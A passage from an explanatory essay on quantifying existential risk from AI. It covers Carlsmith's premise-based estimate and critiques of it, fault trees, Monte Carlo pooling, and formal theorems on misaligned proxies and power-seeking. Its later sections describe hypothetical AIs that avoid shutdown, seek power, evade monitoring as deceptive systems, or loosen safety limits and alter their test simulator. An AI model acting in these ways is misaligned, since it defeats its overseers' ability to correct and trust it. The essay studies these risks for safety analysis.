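Soares thought even 77% was too low, because some catastrophes fall outside the three steps and because he suspected himself of the bias he was describing. To check, he also answered Carlsmith's six original questions, with 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. Doubling the number of steps lowered his total by eight points, or a factor of 1.1, while his three-step total is 17 times Carlsmith's. Most of their disagreement must therefore be about AI and how well people would respond to it, as Soares himself says. Because he was on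 guard against the effect, other people's totals might fall by more.

Carlsmith's numbers pass a similar test. If he had been answering "about 50%" at each step out of habit, cutting the list from six steps to three would have multiplied his total by eight, but the total hardly changed. This is weak evidence in his favor, because he had tried to make the versions agree and was used to thinking in six steps.

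Kokotajlo and the superforecasters both gave higher totals when they judged the whole question directly than their figures for the six premises imply, as Yudkowsky would predict. Routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out and the effect of multiplying medians may explain some of the difference, so neither case is clear evidence of bias.

Carlsmith also restated the argument in terms of avoiding catastrophe, in case readers think it is virtuous to give low probabilities to any claim. In this positive version of the three steps, he gave 35% to APS systems not being feasible by 2070, 65% to safe ones not being much harder to build if APS systems are feasible, and 80% to no catastrophe following even if safe ones are much harder to build. That makes the chance of avoiding catastrophe about 95%. A positive version with six steps (35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%) also gives about 95%.

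Soares was not persuaded, because any one of the positive claims is enough for safety. The rewording doesn't change the arithmetic. A person who answers 50% at every step will still conclude that humanity has a 7 in 8 chance of avoiding catastrophe if there are three steps and a 63 in 64 chance if there are six.

Carlsmith's main reply is that using too few steps can also mislead, because a single premise can hide several things that all have to happen. He gives the example of a prediction that you will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be hit by lightning while a shark is eating you, which should be split up before it is judged. He thinks some arguments do have many parts, and a good formulation lists them without adding more. If one underlying cause would make several steps likely together, that cause should be a separate premise. He thinks the case for AI risk needs at least about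 three parts: AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it.

Carlsmith partly conceded the point to Soares, saying he had been thinking about raising his credence for disempowerment because worlds with a trillion-dollar AI disaster and worlds where humanity loses control might overlap more than he had allowed. The superforecasters later gave that premise a lower probability than he had. He raised his total to more than 10% six months after Soares published the exchange.

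### What survival requires

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, names the two approaches. In a conjunctive model, the catastrophe happens only if every condition on a list holds, while in a disjunctive model any one of several conditions is enough to cause it. The entry classifies Carlsmith's model as conjunctive and Soares's as disjunctive.

Listing the steps needed for survival instead of the steps needed for catastrophe can reverse an argument's conclusion, even if no one becomes more pessimistic about any single question. If survival needs four things, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, humanity survives with probability 0.8⁴ = 41%, and the probability of doom is 59%. Listing separate routes to catastrophe also raises the total. Three independent routes at 5% each give a total of 1 − 0.95³ = 14%, and ten give 40%.

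These totals can be too high for the same reason that long products can be too low, a point made in another forum post, *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy*. Putting a route at 5% when it should be 1% is an error of only four percentage points, but the same error on ten independent routes raises the total from about 10% to about 40%. The calculation also assumes that the routes are independent. If three 5% routes all depend on the same rare event, the total could be as low as 5%.

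Soares offered an example of what he wanted to see beside Carlsmith's list. To reach 2070 alive, he wrote, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. Somebody trying to be suitably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes the chance of survival 22.5%. (He stressed that these were not his own figures.)

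Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that survival requires all three conditions. A mediocre research community might solve an easy problem, and people might survive even if AI arrived early. If humanity had a 30% chance of surviving with at least one condition unmet, its overall chance would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.30 = 46%, about twice the original 22.5%. The total therefore depends as much on whether all three conditions are necessary as on the credences assigned to them.

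Eli Lifland, one of the twelve reviewers, had a related complaint. He thought people should ask which states of the world would be safe from AI and how likely humanity is to reach one, just as players of a strategy board game often aim for a position from which they are likely to win. The final goal would be a world with almost no chance of anyone building an AI that ruins everything. A halfway point might be an agreement among the leading developers to slow down, with weaker AI systems helping to detect dangerous ones.

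He argued that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to picture one dangerous system, or one group of them, and ask whether it would defeat humanity. Safety is harder to achieve than this suggests, because it requires that no developer ever deploys a system that defeats humanity. If 20 deployments each carried an independent 5% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 64%.

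Carlsmith answered that a question about good outcomes in general would bring in human misuse of AI, mediocre futures and other existential risks, which were outside his report. He accepted that his report could have stressed the need for a state in which nobody deploys such systems. Lifland's own estimate was 30% for the six premises together and 35–40% for existential catastrophe of any kind from AI. Since he reached 30% with Carlsmith's own list, using the list does not guarantee a low estimate, although, if he is right, it makes high estimates feel less natural.

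### Trees with more than one route

Most of the alternatives to a simple list combine steps that must all happen with routes that can substitute for one another. Growiec and Prettner use a tree with four probabilities:

- p₁ is the chance that AI able to do every economically valuable task better than people arrives within a chosen period.
- p₂ is the chance that this AI then takes over the most important decisions.
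- p₃ is the chance that its goals are misaligned when it does.
- p₄ is the chance that an AI with good initial goals is not corrigible, meaning that it would resist correction if those goals later turned out to be wrong.

Two branches end in extinction or permanent disempowerment, and no future lies on both, so the formula adds them:

P(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

With every probability at 50%, the branches contribute 12.5% and 6.25%, or about 19% together. Halving p₁ or p₂ halves the total. Halving p₃ lowers the total by only a sixth, to 15.6%, because an AI that starts with good goals can still fail through the second branch. The first two probabilities therefore matter more here than p₃ does, whereas in a plain product such as Carlsmith's, halving the probability of any premise halves the total.

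Very different beliefs can also give nearly the same total. If the AI is certain to arrive, has a 30% chance of taking over, a 30% chance of being misaligned and a 50% chance of not being corrigible, the total is about 20%, as it is when all four probabilities are 50%. But people then have a 70% chance of living with very powerful AI and staying in charge of it, compared with 25% in the other case. Someone deciding whether to build the technology would want to know which case was right. Growiec and Prettner made up the inputs for both because they knew of no expert estimates of the four probabilities.

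The formula assigns no existential risk to worlds without an AI takeover, so it leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse by people. The two economists acknowledge that the total risk should be higher for that reason. The formula also allows no chance of recovery after a takeover by a misaligned AI.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, used a more detailed structure called a fault tree, which engineers have used to study systems such as nuclear power plants. A fault tree starts with the accident at the top and works down through its possible causes. An AND gate means that all the causes below it are necessary, and an OR gate means that any one is enough.

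Six conditions near the top of their tree must all hold. Three give an AI the power to dominate humanity: superintelligence is possible through self-improvement, somebody builds an AI that can start the process, and attempts to contain it fail. The other three make it use that power catastrophically: people fail to give it safe goals, it does not develop safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it.

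Lower down, the tree has many OR gates. For example, somebody could build the starting AI from a new design or by copying a human brain. Each approach to giving an AI safe goals can fail in five ways: nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the engineers make a mistake, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each can happen before or during the AI's self-improvement, which makes ten ways to fail. If each had an independent 5% chance, the approach would fail about 40% of the time. A condition that looks like one modest premise near the top can therefore be very likely once someone counts the causes beneath it.

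In places Barrett and Baum could not tell whether an AND gate or an OR gate was correct, so they drew one marked "AND/OR?". One of these gates covers four kinds of safety measure that developers might build in before an AI starts to improve itself, such as safe goals and a way to keep those goals stable. If each kind has an independent 20% chance of failing and one failure is enough for disaster, the risk is 59%. If all four must fail, the risk is 0.16%, so the choice of gate changes it by a factor of about 370.

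Barrett and Baum put no probabilities in their tree. The tree covers only AI that becomes superintelligent by improving itself, whether quickly or slowly, so it omits superintelligence that people build directly and weaker systems that might still cause a catastrophe. They also assume, without endorsing the view, that a superintelligence able to dominate humanity is not a catastrophe unless it goes on to cause one. Someone who thinks losing control is itself the catastrophe could delete the three conditions about the AI's goals and behavior, which would raise the total.

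In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from the ways humanity could survive. Their argument for doom has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Each premise can fail in two ways, which gives four survival stories. Scientific obstacles might stop AI from becoming that powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If AI systems do become that powerful, their goals might keep them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

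Doom is still a product here, because it requires all four survival stories to fail. If each story has a 50% chance of coming true when the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. At 20% each, it is 41%. Soares's complaint about Carlsmith applies to this structure too, since a person who is moderately hopeful about every story will get a low probability of doom. The four stories also leave out disasters that involve weaker AI, such as a terrorist using it to make a weapon. A ban that lasted 30 years would count as a failed ban, even if it gave researchers time to make AI safe, so its benefit would have to appear as a higher credence in the third story.

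Sienicki and Sienicki have the most inclusive formula. They define C as a civilization-scale catastrophe that involves AI, and E as any of their three existential endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. Q is the probability of avoiding all three endpoints if C happens. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

The formula covers misuse, careless organizations and competition between developers as well as misaligned AI, and it does not assume that these causes are independent. It is this general because it is true by definition, so it gives no information about how likely any of the causes are. Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate its terms.

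The last term matters most for people who expect humanity to recover from disasters. It covers a future in which people gradually hand decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back, without any great disaster along the way. Carlsmith told Soares that basically any story of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI would include his trillion dollars of damage, but gradual disempowerment might involve neither the damage nor an AI that seeks power. If someone thinks a civilization-scale catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, and that such a catastrophe would have a 2% chance of ending in one of the three endpoints, their total is 0.2%. Adding a 1% chance of gradual, permanent disempowerment raises the total to 1.2%, six times as high.

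## Uncertainty about the probabilities themselves

Carlsmith calculated his 5% from single estimates of six probabilities, although he was unsure of all of them. Some analysts have replaced each estimate with a range. One concluded that the best estimate of the risk was far lower than most people in the field believed, but that conclusion depends almost entirely on which kind of average the analyst takes at the end.

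A credence already expresses uncertainty, but people can also be uncertain about a probability itself when it depends on a fact that nobody knows yet. Suppose a coin toss has settled whether the risk from AI is 3% or 33%, and nobody has seen the result. Anyone who has to decide now should treat the risk as 18%, the average of the two.

### How a Monte Carlo simulation works

Monte Carlo simulation is a standard way to carry ranges through a formula. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) calls it ideal for combining several uncertain factors, such as the steps of an AI-driven attack. Applied to Carlsmith's formula, it works like this:

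1. Replace each credence with a distribution, which is a set of possible values with a weight on each. The credence for disempowerment might lie anywhere from 5% to 75%, with values near 40% the most likely.
2. Draw one value at random from each of the six distributions.
3. Multiply the six values and record the product.
4. Repeat the last two steps thousands of times.
5. Sort the products. Their average is the mean, the middle one is the median, and the middle 90% of them form a 90% interval.

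Drawing each value separately assumes that the inputs are independent, meaning that a high value for one does not make a high value for another more likely. An analyst who doubts this can link the inputs with a copula, a function that describes how they vary together.

Researchers also use the method for narrower questions about AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applied it to nine scenarios, each with four risk factors. The spread of the results almost always grew as the assumed AI became more capable, and fixing any one factor would not have removed most of it. EleutherAI's *dynamical models of ai governability* simulates whole futures by drawing values for uncertain rates, such as how often developers of cooperative AI accidentally produce uncooperative systems. It then checks whether uncooperative AI labor stays below a somewhat arbitrary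 threshold of 10%.

### "Dissolving AI Risk"

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), Alex Bates, a health economist who posted as Froolow, applied Monte Carlo simulation to Carlsmith's argument. Bates entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that had said a risk estimate of 3% would be low enough to change its priorities.

Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Bates based the questions on Carlsmith's list but assumed that artificial general intelligence would be invented and set no deadline. Bates also added a question to separate AI that gets out of control from AI that people deliberately use for destruction. The average answers were 97% for incentives, 73% for alignment difficulty, 63% for no deliberate misuse, 85% for exposure to inputs that give the AI power to do great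 damage, 57% for disempowerment and 87% for catastrophe. These averages multiply to 18.7%. When Bates asked for the overall probability directly, the average was 23.2%.

The simulation then created 5,000 imaginary respondents. For each one, it combined a randomly chosen real person's answer to the first question with a randomly chosen person's answer to the second, and so on, and multiplied the six answers. Just over half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. Bates treated each product as the risk in one possible world and concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world, though the risk is very high in a few of them. The headline estimate was 1.6%.

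When an estimate is the product of several probabilities, one low probability makes the whole estimate low, and no high one can offset it, because a probability can't exceed 100%. For example, four probabilities of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth of 100% leaves the product at 1.3%.

Bates took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens in such a large universe. If a coin toss decided whether the universe would have 10 billion other civilizations or none, the expected number would be 5 billion, but there would still be a 50% chance of seeing nobody. The mean is a poor guide to the puzzle, which concerns the chance that the number is zero. For AI, the mean of the distribution over possible probabilities is the quantity we want, because it is the overall chance that the catastrophe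 happens.

### Independent and linked uncertainty

A small example shows how much the mean and the median can differ. Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, independently of the others. This gives 64 equally likely combinations of probabilities.

| Steps at 0.9 | Share of worlds | Risk in each such world | Share of the expected risk |
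|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 34% | 0.008% or less | 0.1% |
| 3 | 31% | 0.07% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 23% | 0.7% | 10% |
| 5 | 9% | 5.9% | 35% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 53% | 53% |

The median risk is 0.07%, and 89% of the worlds have a risk below 1%. That is the pattern Bates found. But the mean is 1.6%, exactly what someone would get by giving each step 50% and multiplying (0.5⁶). For any two uncertain quantities x and y,

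mean of (x × y) = mean of x × mean of y + covariance of x and y

The covariance measures how much the two quantities vary together, and it is zero if they are independent. Uncertainty alone therefore does not lower an expected-value estimate, as long as the ranges have the same means as the single numbers they replace.

Bates's data confirm this. The ordinary averages of the survey answers multiply to 9.7%, and the ordinary mean of the 5,000 simulated totals was also about 9.7%. In a later essay on the same survey, Bates used a baseline of 9.8%. (Allowing for the possibility that researchers solve alignment before a catastrophe can happen cut that to 6.7%, so the structure of the model mattered too.)

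The median is misleading, as we can see by listing the conditions for survival instead of those for catastrophe. If survival requires six things, each with a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, the median chance of survival is 0.07%, and by the same reasoning we would almost certainly live in a doomed world.

Correlation between the probabilities changes the mean. If all six probabilities in the example move together, half of the worlds have a risk of 53% and the other half a risk of one in a million, so the mean rises from 1.6% to 27%. If high values for some steps tended to come with low values for others, the mean could fall below 1.6%.

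Someone who gives properly conditional credences has already allowed for correlation, and in the linked example their six credences would multiply to 27%. Carlsmith meant his credences to be conditional, so his 5% needs no further correction for correlation unless one thinks he conditioned badly.

However, mixing different people's answers loses the correlation between each person's answers. A commenter on Bates's essay imagined one person who gives 10% to every step and another who gives 99%. Their overall probabilities are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Building imaginary respondents from random mixtures of the two people's answers gives a mean of only 2.6%, because hardly any mixture gives 99% at every step.

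Bates argued that the correlations in the survey were modest, but also reported that keeping each real respondent's six answers together raised the mean from 9.7% to 17.3% and the headline average from 1.6% to 2.3%. Bates did not think a difference of this size mattered much to an argument about orders of magnitude. But the higher mean nearly doubles the expected loss and is close to the 18.7% that Bates set out to correct.

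### Averaging different people's estimates

Bates's 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. This method converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds from all n forecasts together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back into a probability. For example, forecasts of 1% and 10% have odds of 1 to 99 and 1 to 9. The geometric mean of these odds is about 1 to 30, a probability of 3.2%, while the ordinary average of the two probabilities is 5.5%.

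The geometric figure is lower because it compares forecasts by the ratio of their odds. Going from 1% down to 0.01% changes the odds by about the same factor as going from 1% up to 50%, but it hardly moves an ordinary average. Above 50% the effect reverses, so forecasts of 90% and 99% pool to 96.8%, higher than their ordinary average of 94.5%. This explains the apparent drop from 18.7% to 1.6% in Bates's essay. Geometric pooling raised the averages for the individual questions, where most answers were high, and then lowered the average of the totals, where most were low.

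The choice of average matters a great deal for published estimates of AI risk. The ten overall estimates from reviewers of Carlsmith's report, listed in the second section, have an ordinary average of 12.4% and a geometric average of 1.5%. Leaving out Thorstad, who gave 0.00002%, more than triples the geometric average, to 5.0%, but raises the ordinary average only to 13.8%. Leaving out Kokotajlo, who gave 65%, nearly halves the ordinary average, to 6.6%. Bates's headline figure was similarly sensitive to extreme answers, rising to about 7% without the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question.

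Geometric pooling has a good record on resolved questions. Satopää and colleagues found in 2014 that it beat ordinary averaging on 69 geopolitical questions put to about 1,300 forecasters. On 847 resolved questions from Metaculus, its average Brier score (the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better) was 0.116, against 0.122 for ordinary averaging. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the scores by more than the choice of average did.

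The geometric average also responds more than the ordinary average when an expert revises a very low estimate. Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10% probability and a well-informed insider gives it one in 1,000. If the insider's figure falls to one in 10,000, the geometric average drops from 1.0% to 0.3%, while the ordinary average stays at about 5%. And if all the forecasters agree on how strongly some new evidence counts, the geometric average is the same whether they pool their forecasts before or after taking that evidence into account.

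The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues the opposite. In its example, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. Geometric pooling gives every event 32.5%, so the probabilities add up to 97.5%. Rescaling fixes the total, but then the probability of one event depends on whether anyone asked about the others. The post also objects that a single unreliable forecaster can pull the pooled odds arbitrarily close to zero by giving an absurdly small number. A commenter pointed out that with ordinary averaging, one estimate that is far too high can dominate the result. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth says one in 10, the average is one in 100.

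Its better argument is about what the forecasts represent. If one of several models is right and nobody knows which, the probability is the ordinary average of what they imply, weighted by each model's plausibility. Even a prominent advocate of geometric pooling recommends ordinary averaging in that case. Estimates of AI risk fall between rival models and informed opinions on shared evidence, but the gap between one person's 65% and another's 0.00002% is too large to come from slightly different readings of the same evidence. For an expected-value calculation, a weighted ordinary average seems the better default, provided one also checks how much of it comes from one or two people.

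The case for ordinary averaging is clearer when the uncertainty is your own. Suppose a bet wins $80 or loses $20, and the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. Given what you know, the chance of winning is 25%, so the bet is worth $5 on average. If you used the geometric mean of the odds instead, you would get a chance of 9% and turn the bet down.

### When the spread matters

The spread around the mean does matter if someone can learn the true risk before making a decision. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, its probability is equally likely to be zero or 20%, and a $3 trillion program would halve that probability. Without further information, the program saves an expected $5 trillion, for a net value of $2 trillion. If research could first reveal the true risk, the government would run the program only if the risk were 20%, in which case its net value would be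 $7 trillion. Averaged over both possibilities, that is $3.5 trillion, so the research is worth up to $1.5 trillion. The research would be worth nothing if the risk were already known to be exactly 10%.

Research is worth less when the protection is cheap. If the program cost $10 billion, a government should run it based on the average risk alone. Learning the truth first would save only $5 billion in expectation, because the government would skip the program in the safe world.

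Bates similarly recommended more research into whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over. Answers to that question best distinguished the simulated low-risk worlds from the high-risk ones. They also accounted for most of the difference between the self-described experts, who put the probability of disempowerment at 76%, and the whole sample, which put it at 57%.

However, the survey can't show how much such research would reveal. One person may say 50% because they think the outcome depends on chance events decades away. Another may say 50% because they think alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible, and researchers might soon discover which. Only the second person's uncertainty makes early research valuable. The respondents' differing answers also shouldn't be treated as a set of possible worlds, since some respondents may be wrong.

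### Two working models

In 2023 a project called Modelling Transformative AI Risk published an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument in Analytica, a program that draws models as diagrams and runs simulations on them. Users can enter their own six credences or choose those of Carlsmith and his reviewers. The model can also fit bell curves to the logarithm of the odds given by the reviewers' answers. When these curves are centered on the reviewers' medians, about 10% of the simulated overall probabilities are above 17%, and about 5% are above 27%.

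The model's builders tested Bates's claim by starting with Carlsmith's credences and gradually widening the uncertainty around all six. The median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean stayed almost flat. They attributed the mean's slight decline to holding each input's median fixed instead of its mean. They concluded that the apparent fall in risk was an illusion for expected-value decisions. The model treats the inputs as independent, so it cannot show how much correlation between them would add.

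The Analytica model also lets users combine Carlsmith's argument with broader considerations and choose how much weight each gets. Some of these considerations raise the estimate, such as the idea that a more intelligent species tends to displace others, and some lower it, such as the poor record of past predictions of doom. If the six premises imply 10% and the broader considerations 2%, the weighted average is 8% when the premises count three times as much and 6% when both count equally. Participants in a workshop on the model favored equal weights. They also thought the trillion-dollar disaster did not fit some takeover scenarios well, such as one in which people legitimately hand power to an AI that only seems aligned.

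*Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* (2026) uses a bow-tie diagram, an industrial safety tool that shows causes on the left, an accident in the middle and consequences on the right. The accident is loss of human control over advanced AI by 2070. Six threats could lead to it, each with two or three barriers in the way. Deceptive AI, for example, has a 20% chance of arising, and its three barriers (training the AI to accept correction, monitoring it, and alignment techniques) fail 60%, 50% and 45% of the time. That path contributes 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 2.7%. Malicious misuse has only a 10% chance of arising, but it has just two barriers and contributes almost as much, 2.5%.

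Adding the six paths and simulating the ranges gave a median of 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. The sensitivity test moved related inputs to the ends of their ranges together:

| Inputs changed | Effect on the 12.8% |
|---|---|
| Initial probabilities of all six threats | 8.2% to 17.9% |
| Alignment techniques | 11.5% to 14.1% |
| International governance, or shutdown mechanisms | about 5–6% of the total either way |
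| Access controls and licensing | about 4% of the total either way |

The narrow interval comes mainly from drawing every input independently, which lets high and low values cancel out, so it is not the sign of robustness the paper takes it to be. Moving the threat probabilities alone takes the result well outside the interval. Setting every threat and barrier to the favorable end of its published range gives about 4%, and using the unfavorable ends gives about 30%. Errors in the same direction are plausible because many of the inputs are the analyst's inferences from the same few reports. For the same reason, the result's agreement with expert estimates is weak evidence that it is right.

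The 12.8% is the probability of losing control, not of existential catastrophe. The model includes further barriers after control is lost, and its figures imply about a 2.9% chance of reaching the consequence that covers marginalization, disempowerment and extinction. The paper is more reassuring about those later barriers than its numbers justify. It describes an expected severity of 1.85 on a 10-point scale as the severity if control is lost, but the formula for that figure already multiplies by the chance of losing control. Dividing by that chance gives a severity of about 14, which exceeds the scale because the formula adds up consequences that can happen together.

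## What formal models say about misalignment and takeover

The inputs to the calculation that people disagree about most are how likely AI systems are to be misaligned and how likely misaligned systems are to take over. Several researchers have proved mathematically that a powerful AI would do great harm under certain conditions, but the proofs do not show how likely those conditions are.

### Optimizing an imperfect stand-in

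Nobody can write down everything people want, so developers train AI systems on a proxy for it, such as people's ratings of the systems' answers. Goodhart's law, an idea from economics, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A small error in the proxy may do little harm while an AI is weak, but a lot of harm once the AI is good at finding whatever scores highest.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) imagine developers who train an AI until its values are guaranteed to be similar to people's, and then let it reshape the world. As the AI's power grows without limit, the world ends up in whichever state the AI values most. The AI's values count as catastrophic if this reduces the world's expected value by human standards to the lowest possible level.

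The smallest example is a railway junction with two switches, which have four possible settings. People rate the settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the one rated 0 makes two trains collide. An AI that agrees with people about the first three settings but rates the collision at 1 will choose it. This AI passes any test that allows disagreement about a quarter of the settings. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and the developers would have to rule out even one mistake in a million.

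One of the paper's theorems covers a world that varies continuously, such as a box in which each atom can be anywhere. The AI passes the test if its rating is within a tolerance α of the human rating in more than a share 1 − β of sampled states. However small α and β are, some catastrophic set of values passes. The proof takes the human ratings and adds a spike at the worst possible state, so that the AI rates this state highest. The AI still passes if the spike is narrow enough that few sampled states fall within it.

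Teaching an AI about everything people care about does not remove the problem, because the AI might weigh those things differently. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant AI that values both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. On a fixed budget it has to trade one for the other, and if it gives satisfaction too little weight, it may serve as many meals as possible without satisfying any customers.

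The railway result is less pessimistic if people would be perfectly happy with many states. If they give the top rating to 10% of states and use at least three ratings, a catastrophic proxy has to misjudge all of those perfect states and at least one more, so a test that allows only 5% disagreement excludes it. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the definition does not count an AI as catastrophic if it rates a disaster exactly as highly as the perfect states and so might choose either.

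### From possible to probable

Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. They call the proxy in their proof "not particularly natural" and expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if the test is strict. Calculating the probability of catastrophe would require a prior, meaning a probability for each set of values that training might produce.

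The choice of prior can matter a great deal. Suppose the world has a million possible states, of which 90% are terrible. People rate the best state 0.9, and the AI's ratings are wrong for 1% of the states, or 10,000 of them, so it passes a test that allows 1% disagreement. If the wrong ratings are random numbers between 0 and 1, unrelated to how good the states are, about 1,000 of them will be above 0.9. The AI's top-rated state is then almost certainly one of the mistakes, and there is about a 90% chance that it is terrible. But if no rating is off by more than 0.1, the AI's top-rated state must be worth at least 0.7 to people, and the chance of disaster is zero.

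Machine-learning systems tend to learn simple functions, so Cross and colleagues suggest a prior that favors simple values. But simplicity depends on the language used to describe a function, and changing the language can make the probability of any particular function arbitrarily large or small. Choosing between languages would require evidence about how training works.

### How much an AI would need to know about human preferences

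*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) assumes a probability distribution over what people want, which makes it possible to prove claims about expected results. In its model, a designer gives an AI a fixed objective that approximates the designer's preferences. The objective is consequentialist, meaning it scores only outcomes, not how the AI reaches them. The AI learns how the world works and then picks the plan with the highest expected score.

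They place the threshold for catastrophe between the value of an AI that knows nothing and the value of a superintelligent AI with a random objective. The first AI is useless but harmless, like a robot with an untrained neural network that falls over and lies there. The second might rearrange the world into something of no use to anyone. They assume the first value is much higher than the second.

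Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information about human preferences that the objective must contain if expected performance is to stay above the threshold:

bits required ≥ (1/a) × D

Here a measures attainability, which is the chance that a capable AI could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. D measures the gap between the threshold and the value of pursuing a random objective, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The designer has to identify many safe outcomes because most will turn out to be impossible, and the AI will need alternatives.

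Marklund and colleagues give the example of an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If its objective penalizes outages, the AI might loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, and then alter the simulator that tests its code. The designer could forbid both tricks after noticing them, but there are too many others to list in advance. They suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes of data, and that the designer might need millions or billions of these descriptions.

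The bound depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. In the paper's simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose 1% are safe, the AI has to reach a safe one at least half the time, and any given outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. The formula then requires about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The requirement becomes impractical to meet only if safe outcomes are so rare that picking one out takes a vast amount of data. The theorem doesn't establish that they are that rare, though they may be, since most random strings of data look nothing like the records of a working grid.

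The theorem also assumes that learning how people feel about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This is not true of real preferences, because someone who dislikes one blackout will probably dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the requirement would stay very large, but they assume that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. If the groups were broad and each had a 10% chance of containing something attainable, the factor 1/a would be 10 instead of a billion.

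They also prove that, with even a little information about human preferences, a suitable objective can make an AI better than harmless, provided the designer limits how hard the AI optimizes. The main theorem assumes that the objective never changes, whereas an AI that kept asking people what they wanted would need less information at the start. Most current systems stop learning before release and do not explicitly maximize anything afterwards, so it is unclear how far the theorem applies to them.

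The catastrophe in this theorem need not be extinction, which affects how large a loss to multiply by its probability. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), the same three researchers measure damage on a scale between the value of the world if nobody deploys the AI and the value of a world whose history has nothing to do with human preferences. In their toy example these values are 7.8 and 0, so an AI that achieves 3.9 has undone half of the benefits. They reject the worst possible world as a reference point because people usually fear an AI that harms them as a side effect, as loggers harm the animals in a rainforest, rather than one that sets out to torture them.

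### Whether most goals lead to power-seeking

Another attempt to do without the missing prior starts from the claim that nearly all goals are easier to achieve with power. This claim is called instrumental convergence, and Carlsmith's premises rely on it.

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals and prove that, in many environments, the best plan for most goals keeps options open. Suppose an AI can either accept shutdown or move to any of 99 other states and stay there. If each of the 100 states is equally likely to be its favorite, the chance that it prefers shutdown is 1%.

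Thorstad objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the case for existential risk needs a much stronger claim, namely that AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Turner and colleagues' theorem is about avoiding shutdown, and they only conjecture that AI systems would also gather resources at everyone else's expense.

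Thorstad also questions what counting options can show. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the AI counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favor going there, so designers could easily remove the danger. If a sophisticated AI would instead see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to its behavior.

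Thorstad's deepest objection concerns the phrase "most goals". The theorem compares an AI's goals with versions that shuffle the same values among the outcomes. Thorstad, for example, would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Shuffling his values could make him prefer robbery, and if blackmail and murder are also options, most of the shuffles would make him a criminal. It does not follow that he was lucky to avoid becoming one, because his upbringing did not pick his values at random. Training does not pick an AI's values at random either.

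Training might still encourage power-seeking. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that power often helps a system get results that its trainers reward. If the trainers punish only the power-seeking they can see, they may teach the system to seek power discreetly.

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* is the best formal reply to the critics. He describes an AI's position by the set of gambles over final outcomes it could bring about. In his strongest sense of power, one position is more powerful than another if it offers every gamble the other does and also lets the AI shift the odds a little further in every direction. Tarsney proves that any AI that maximizes expected utility, and is not indifferent between all outcomes, will choose the more powerful position, and will even accept some sacrifice or risk to reach it.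 Because this holds whatever the AI's goals are, the result needs no prior over goals, and the objection about shuffled values doesn't apply.

However, real choices rarely meet the condition, because most open some possibilities and close others. A takeover, for instance, rules out every future in which people were never overthrown, and an AI that cared about those futures might not want to take over. Tarsney also proves that neither power nor any other convergent goal can rank all the options an AI might face. He thinks his results predict more about systems with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. If so, the systems most able to take over are also the most likely to want to, and a person's credence that an AI could take over should rise together with their credence that it would want to.

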